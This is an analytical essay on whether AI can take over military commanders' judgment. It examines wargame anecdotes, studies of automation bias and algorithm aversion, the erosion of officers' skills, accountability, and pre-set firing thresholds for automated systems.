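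A machine can beat an opponent who reacts to its moves and has information it lacks. *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* explains that such settings, including military conflict, are harder than chess because the value of a move depends partly on what the player would have done in other circumstances. A bluff in poker, for instance, works only if the same player sometimes bets the same way with a strong hand. AI systems have still beaten human experts at six-player poker, according to *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, although most AI bases its inferences on people's visible actions, not their motives. But poker has fixed rules, whereas in war an enemy can do something that nobody had thought of as a move.

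This reply is much stronger than the argument from logic, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Hunter and Bowen said that no amount of data or computing could ever be enough, whereas the reply is that machines lack good feedback on the problems that matter most in command. Generals lack it too, as Gerras and Hill argued from Kahneman's conditions for trustworthy intuition. The lack of feedback is a reason to doubt both and to compare them directly.

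### The exercise that left out Taiwan

Wilcox and Metcalf offer an exercise of 1 July 2025 as evidence that AI cannot reason abductively. Army officers on the basic course for strategists had to propose an American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack, and they could consult Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But it left out Taiwan, which never appeared in Donovan's output either. The lead facilitator said student proposals had neglected Taiwan since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that Donovan omitted Taiwan because it appeared in neither the scenario nor the students' papers.

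The students missed Taiwan as well, so the exercise does not reveal a human ability that the machine lacked. The one person who noticed had seen earlier classes and saw that a familiar topic was missing, which is closer to induction than abduction. Taiwan was not a new idea either, because it appears constantly in the training data of any model that has learned from a large body of writing about China and the United States. A simpler explanation for the omission is that Donovan answered the question the students asked. Wilcox and Metcalf define abduction as deciding in the face of "the unknown and unknowable", but Taiwan's relevance was neither. If something really is unknowable, a human strategist cannot infer it either.

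They describe no control group, do not give the prompts, and call their evidence anecdotal. They say Donovan ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in another game later that month, but do not name the model used on 1 July. If it was also GPT-4o, we can learn little from the result about the much stronger models of late 2026. A fair test would give the same crisis to experienced strategists and to a current model, several times each, with some important consideration deliberately left out of the briefing. Judges who did not know which answers came from machines could then count how often the strategists and the model noticed the omission.

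### Who decides what matters

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay accept that machines may become very good at inference but still defend the human role. In their 2020 paper for Brookings, they borrow from economics to divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction means inferring missing data, and judgment, in their special sense, means specifying how much each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier. When one of two things that people use together becomes easier to get, the other usually becomes more valuable, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect greater reliance on AI to make people more important in war. They also think that wars fought with AI could drag on with ambiguous results and crises of legitimacy.

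Under this division, a commander who sees the enemy hauling off his guns needs prediction to tell whether he is really retreating and whether an attack would succeed, and judgment to decide whether destroying his army is worth losing a settlement with his ruler. Much of what Hunter and Bowen call abduction would count as prediction here, since a hidden intention is a kind of missing data. Goldfarb and Lindsay can therefore accept that machines could do much of this work and still reserve the political side of coup d'oeil for people.

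A machine might also predict the payoffs well if a government's leaders have made up their minds. It could read everything the government has said about its aims and estimate how its leaders would rank the possible outcomes. But if the leaders are undecided or disagree, there is no settled ranking to predict, and somebody has to make one.

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes this happening in a working headquarters. The staff there used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to help design a campaign. The command has to prepare for combat, manage an alliance and carry out policy, often at once. The models kept producing tidy accounts of the command's purpose, but each failed in a different place, usually because it put one role above another. Because new versions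 took so little effort to produce, the planners could compare them and see where each failed. They eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single purpose and accept three roles, each with its own missions.

Denzel found the models useful for locating the hard choices but thinks they could not have made those choices. Priority, he writes, is "not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority." He worries that staffs will accept a balanced and complete-looking plan in which nobody has decided what to sacrifice. This is one planner's account of one headquarters, and the models' tendency to balance everything may disappear with better models or blunter instructions. A model will rank objectives if someone asks it to, but like a brilliant major on the staff, it has no authority to make the ranking binding. Denzel's point is therefore mostly about who is entitled to decide,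 and a more intelligent machine would not change that.

James Johnson, who has brought Clausewitz's idea of military genius into the debate over automated command, doubts that an army could avoid the problem by using AI only for tactics. In a short essay for CSIS, he argues that the strategic effects of tactical decisions made with AI will be inherently difficult to contain once the handoff between people and machines goes wrong. A crew that accepts a tool's recommendation to strike the retreating army may end the peace talks, even though the tool made no strategic decision. Johnson also says that large, cheap datasets are not enough in war, where the commander's intentions, the rules of engagement and moral leadership matter as well. Software can take rules and stated intentions into account, up to a point, but moral leadership is harder to put into instructions.

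### Answering for the decision

A machine might find the right course of action and still be unable to take responsibility for it. This argument would stand even if all the arguments about inference failed. An officer who orders an attack can defend it to a superior, lose his command over it or face a court martial. Clausewitz thought determination was courage in the face of this responsibility. Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to "own" their plans because a person will have to brief the plan and live with the consequences.

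Wilcox and Metcalf also say that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops, which comes from an intuitive understanding of their morale and abilities. A machine might do well at the part of this that depends on information. It could conceivably judge from sick lists and repair records how close a battalion was to exhaustion, and be right more often than a general who is attached to it. But the bond also means that the general suffers when soldiers die. A system with nothing to lose won't waver, but it also lacks the fear of being wrong that makes officers re-examine their decisions.

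Gerras and Hill would reply, as they did about intuition, that results matter more than human-like means. Soldiers might well agree. If a machine's plans reliably got more of them home, it would be hard to justify a worse plan because its author could feel remorse. This is a good reply to the claim that only a human mind can reach a good decision. But someone must first decide which results count, and a bereaved family cannot learn from a good average why this attack took place or who will stop the next one.

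The usual compromise is for the machine to recommend and the commander to remain responsible, but this may not be enough in law. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a British study that drew on interviews with defence practitioners and legal experts, names legal accountability among the main difficulties of using AI in battlefield command. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research, warns that the boundary between recommendation and autonomous action is ambiguous and that current doctrine does not resolve the resulting gaps in accountability. A commander can fairly be blamed for a plan he had an hour to question, but if he has only a few seconds to press "approve", he has hardly made a decision, even though he may still be responsible on paper.

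## Whether reliance on AI weakens officers' own judgment

Even with an hour to question a machine's plan, a commander has to know what to ask. Critics fear that officers who rely on AI will lose this ability. Some may trust the machine and accept mistakes they could have spotted, which is called automation bias. Others may become worse at planning because software now does it for them. Lieutenants who join a headquarters where software already does the planning may never learn how. An on-screen warning might make officers check a plan they would otherwise have trusted, but it would not teach new lieutenants to plan.

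Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders who keep deferring to algorithms stop exercising coup d'oeil, and the faculty erodes. They also warn that officers may all miss the same surprise if every headquarters uses similar models, and that the software may contain political choices the commander never sees.

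Their argument depends on the claim that practice builds coup d'oeil. They say Clausewitz believed this, while allowing for some innate talent, but he says it much more clearly about tact of judgment. Their case may still hold, because tact matters most in the small, varied work that a staff is likely to hand to software first, so an army could lose much of its tact even if it lost no geniuses.

### Deferring to a machine

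Wilcox and Metcalf saw automation bias in an Army War College game about the Pacific on 18 July 2025. The organizers at first discouraged one team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked the Donovan system for a solution. Donovan's plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the bad start delayed the team's adjustments and nearly made it lose.

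One game can show that officers are sometimes slow to drop a machine's plan even after they have found the fault in it, but not how often this happens or whether it happens because the plan came from a machine. People also cling to the first proposal a colleague makes, so the team might have been just as slow to drop the same plan if a colonel had suggested it. To test this, researchers would need to have a person propose the bad plan to some of the teams.

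*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, the cadets tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. Military education may be the reason, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and most took only about 12 minutes to complete a survey in which no lives were at stake.

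Israeli personnel made the opposite error, trusting the software too little, in a study whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The 2,015 participants used a replica of a real targeting system and showed strong algorithm aversion, meaning that they rejected the software's advice in favour of their own judgment, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced the aversion and led people to weigh recommendations more thoughtfully. Aversion can be as deadly as deference. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner and shot it down.

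Research on other kinds of work also complicates the case against deferring to AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite a 2024 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, as confirming that people with AI can outperform people alone if they actively check its output. They appear to mean *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), but its main result was that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

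Automation bias is a poor explanation for those losses. People who accepted every recommendation from a stronger AI would have performed as well as the AI, so those who did worse presumably overruled or altered good advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from the small share of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when people and AI divided the work, which suggests that only reviewing a finished plan may be the wrong role for a commander. But the studies differed widely, so their average is a weak guide to any particular headquarters.

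Automation bias could still develop in a headquarters, because deference may take time to grow. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Pfaff, citing John Zerilli and others, similarly argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. The experiments probably understate how far a staff would defer to software that was nearly always right, because a cadet taking a short survey has not had a year of good advice from the same tool. Deferring to such software might still lead to fewer deaths than overruling it, unless its rare errors were disastrous, which an enemy would try to ensure.

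Vigilance also doesn't help commanders weigh options they never see. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". For example, when aircraft have minutes of fuel left, the AI may highlight a single building, and the alternatives disappear before anyone has weighed them. Human staffs have always filtered what commanders see, but commanders can ask staff officers what they left out. With software, they can find out only if its designers made it record the options it rejected.

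### Shared models and hidden choices

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the use of the same AI systems across a force "algorithmic monoculture". They fear it will remove the differences in thinking that let one officer notice a deception others have missed. Armies have lost those differences without computers, as the Prussians did at Jena. But copies of one model can all misread a given report in the same way, which the Prussian generals would not all have done, so an enemy who finds a trick that fools one headquarters can use it on the rest.

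They call the political problem "delegated infopolitik", meaning that consequential political and ethical choices are built into a system's design, where the commander can't see them. The Maven demonstrations, for instance, compare strikes by time, distance and fuel, but not by their effect on peace talks. Somebody chose those measures, perhaps without seeing the choice as political. This is a real danger, but an army could fix it more easily than it could restore a lost skill. Software settings are easier to find and change than a general's assumptions, which few generals record in a form that others can inspect.

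### Skills that officers lose or never gain

The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias can make people less likely to use and maintain their own expertise. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines how this might happen to the commander of a battlegroup (roughly 600 to 1,200 troops) who has trained for years with a personal AI agent called Niner+. The agent checks his plans, watches for his habitual mistakes and plays the enemy against him. According to the essay, a commander's intuition comes from studying theory, practising repeatedly and learning from success and failure. Each time he relies on Niner+, he may get a little less of all three, building up a "cognitive debt". If the agent then fails in battle, he may panic.

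This argument is plausible, but it doesn't rest on measurements. Niner+ might even give the commander more practice, since it provides an opponent whenever he wants one. Pfaff cites a 2025 MIT Media Lab study as a sign that using AI reduces the brain's cognitive capacity, but its participants were writing essays, which is very different from commanding a battlegroup. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

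In a direct test, some staffs would use AI for a year while others planned without it. All of them would then plan the same operation without AI, and judges who did not know which staffs had used it would compare the results. An army could include this final task in an exercise that already simulates the loss of its network.

The lieutenant is in a worse position than the battlegroup commander, because he has no old skill to recover. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that officers form their judgment partly by interpreting doctrine to reach decisions, and that this effort makes the judgment their own. An officer can get a yes or no from a language model without thinking through any of the conditions behind it. Biggs describes officers developing coup d'oeil as they rise from junior to senior posts. If he is right, some tedious staff work is part of a general's education, and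 an army that automates it now may not notice the loss until today's lieutenants are colonels.

A captain learns much more about judgment from deciding which of three conflicting reports to believe than from copying grid references between slides. Tools that generate whole courses of action take over both kinds of work. The Cove's essay suggests another way junior officers could miss chances to learn. A commander may have trusted an AI agent for years and known a young intelligence officer for only a few weeks when the two disagree. If he stops asking for the officer's view, the officer loses the chance to be wrong and learn from it.

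AI could also give officers practice they now lack. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, point out that officers who become familiar with an exercise may learn to beat the scenario rather than a thinking opponent. Human opponents can surprise them, but this takes experienced people and long preparation. Garinet and Murphy propose AI opponents that adapt as the officers play. Instructors would remain in charge, and standard training would still come first.

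Simulator training would partly meet Kahneman's conditions for trustworthy intuition, because an officer could fight the same kind of battle fifty times and learn the result each time. To check that officers had not just learned to beat the simulator, the army could test whether they did better than others against a human opponent they had never met.

### Learning to judge the machine

Some writers expect commanders to need a different skill, which would make the loss of the old one matter less. Bollmann and Heltberg (2023), in *The Strategic Corporal, the Tactical General, and the Digital Coup d'oeil*, adapt the traditional idea to forces in which networked sensors and AI are changing how people produce and use knowledge. The corporal in their title is a junior leader whose local decision can affect a whole war, and the general is a senior leader who uses modern communications to direct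 small units from afar. Hill and Blair quote a narrower idea of a new coup d'oeil, a sense of when to trust a model. But officers would have to learn this skill too, by finding out when the model had been wrong, and they often could not find that out for a campaign plan.

When software proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do, Pfaff would focus on the whole team of people and machines instead of on trust in the model. He would assess the team for what he calls "cognitive fit" with its surroundings. Commanders would ask whether the team presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations that can guide action, and revises them as feedback comes in. They would repeat the assessment with each round of decisions and watch for drift. Machines would do more of the sorting and detecting, and soldiers would spend more time challenging the results. Pfaff compares the trust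 this requires to trust in one's senses, which can be good enough without being perfect.

Pfaff acknowledges the paradox that AI is valuable because it takes over mental work, but doing so makes people less competent and may weaken the whole team. Measuring fit does not remove the paradox, because a team could score well for months while its human members forgot how to work alone, and nobody would notice until the network failed. Some of the assessment should therefore take place with the AI turned off. People also probably cannot challenge a picture of the situation that they could not have assembled themselves. The soldiers in Pfaff's example of the armoured vehicles could guess at a feint because they knew what a real defence looked like.

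### Remedies in the headquarters

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult AI, to break the models in training so that they see the limitations for themselves, and to stop using AI whenever they no longer understand the plan. The game of 18 July suggests that making a team wait is not enough. A stricter rule would require the team to write down its own plan, including the resources it needs, before anyone opens the software. The players might become attached to their plan, but they could compare it with the machine's.

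Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose "narrative audits", which record a commander's reasoning so that others can hold him to it. They also want officers to routinely challenge the machine's conclusions, and headquarters to log signs of bias and keep a way of working without computers. However, an officer in a hurry can ask the model to write the narrative. Explaining the plan aloud to someone who is free to interrupt would be harder to fake.

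Sam White (2026), deputy director of the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, proposes that commanders audit their staffs at random by having them reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-generated plan. This seems the most practical of the proposals, because a headquarters that audits one plan in twenty keeps most of the speed the software provides. If commanders kept the results, they could also see whether their staffs were getting worse at this task.

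Interventions can target technical design and organizations as well as training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines both alongside users, and the Israeli experiments suggest that design can change how carefully people weigh advice.

### Orders given in advance

White's larger argument is that nobody will make the decisions in the fastest fighting, whereas all these remedies assume that a person still does. The American strategist John Boyd described decision-making as a loop in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. White thinks automation is reducing this to "predict-act". Software forecasts what the enemy will do, gives the forecast a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold. White says that air defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome already work like this. The commander's job is then to set the threshold beforehand. White would require near-certainty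 in an unclear crisis, where a mistaken shot could start a war, and accept less certainty in a fast defensive battle.

Setting such a threshold takes judgment. Suppose that shooting at something harmless would do nine times as much damage as failing to shoot at a real threat. Shooting is then the better choice only if the chance of a real threat is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Software can estimate the chance of a threat, but somebody has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, which is judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. If peace talks begin overnight, the ratio may rise from nine to ninety, but the threshold stays where the commander set it. The software's estimate can also be wrong, and White warns that an enemy may distort it deliberately by feeding the sensors false signals. He wants systems to respond to uncertainty by defending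 or standing by, because two automated forces could otherwise be at war before their leaders knew that a crisis had begun.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects AI to control at least the decisive opening battles of wars after 2030, and he expects any side that keeps people in the loop to lose. People would still decide whether to start the war and write the commander's intent, which he thinks may run to tens of thousands of pages. It would have to spell out the moral limits that earlier plans left to human commanders. Lacey concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than any staff before them, because "the decisive battles will be over before anyone learns from experience."

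The claim that the slower side must lose goes well beyond any evidence from the Air Force trials, but Lacey's point about education could be right even if that claim is false. His procedure for writing the intent is harder to accept. Teams of people and AI would run thousands of simulations and offer the staff the most promising options. This would introduce the triage trap into the writing of the document that is supposed to control the machines. Clausewitz would also have required the commander to carry the intent in his head, and no commander could do that with tens of thousands of pages.

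Neither White nor Lacey explains how officers will learn to set good limits once machines make the decisions that officers used to learn from. Today's commanders know what a rule is likely to miss partly because, as lieutenants, they faced situations that the rules did not fit. Simulation could replace some of this experience. An officer could set a threshold, run it through a thousand invented crises overnight, and study the cases in which the system fired at the wrong thing. No general has had such fast feedback on a standing order. A separate article in War on the Rocks suggests that commanders build trust in AI agents by observing how the agents perform when cut off from command. But an officer reviewing the simulated cases still has to recognize a bad decision, and he will be better at it if he has made some of the same decisions himself, under pressure and without the machine.
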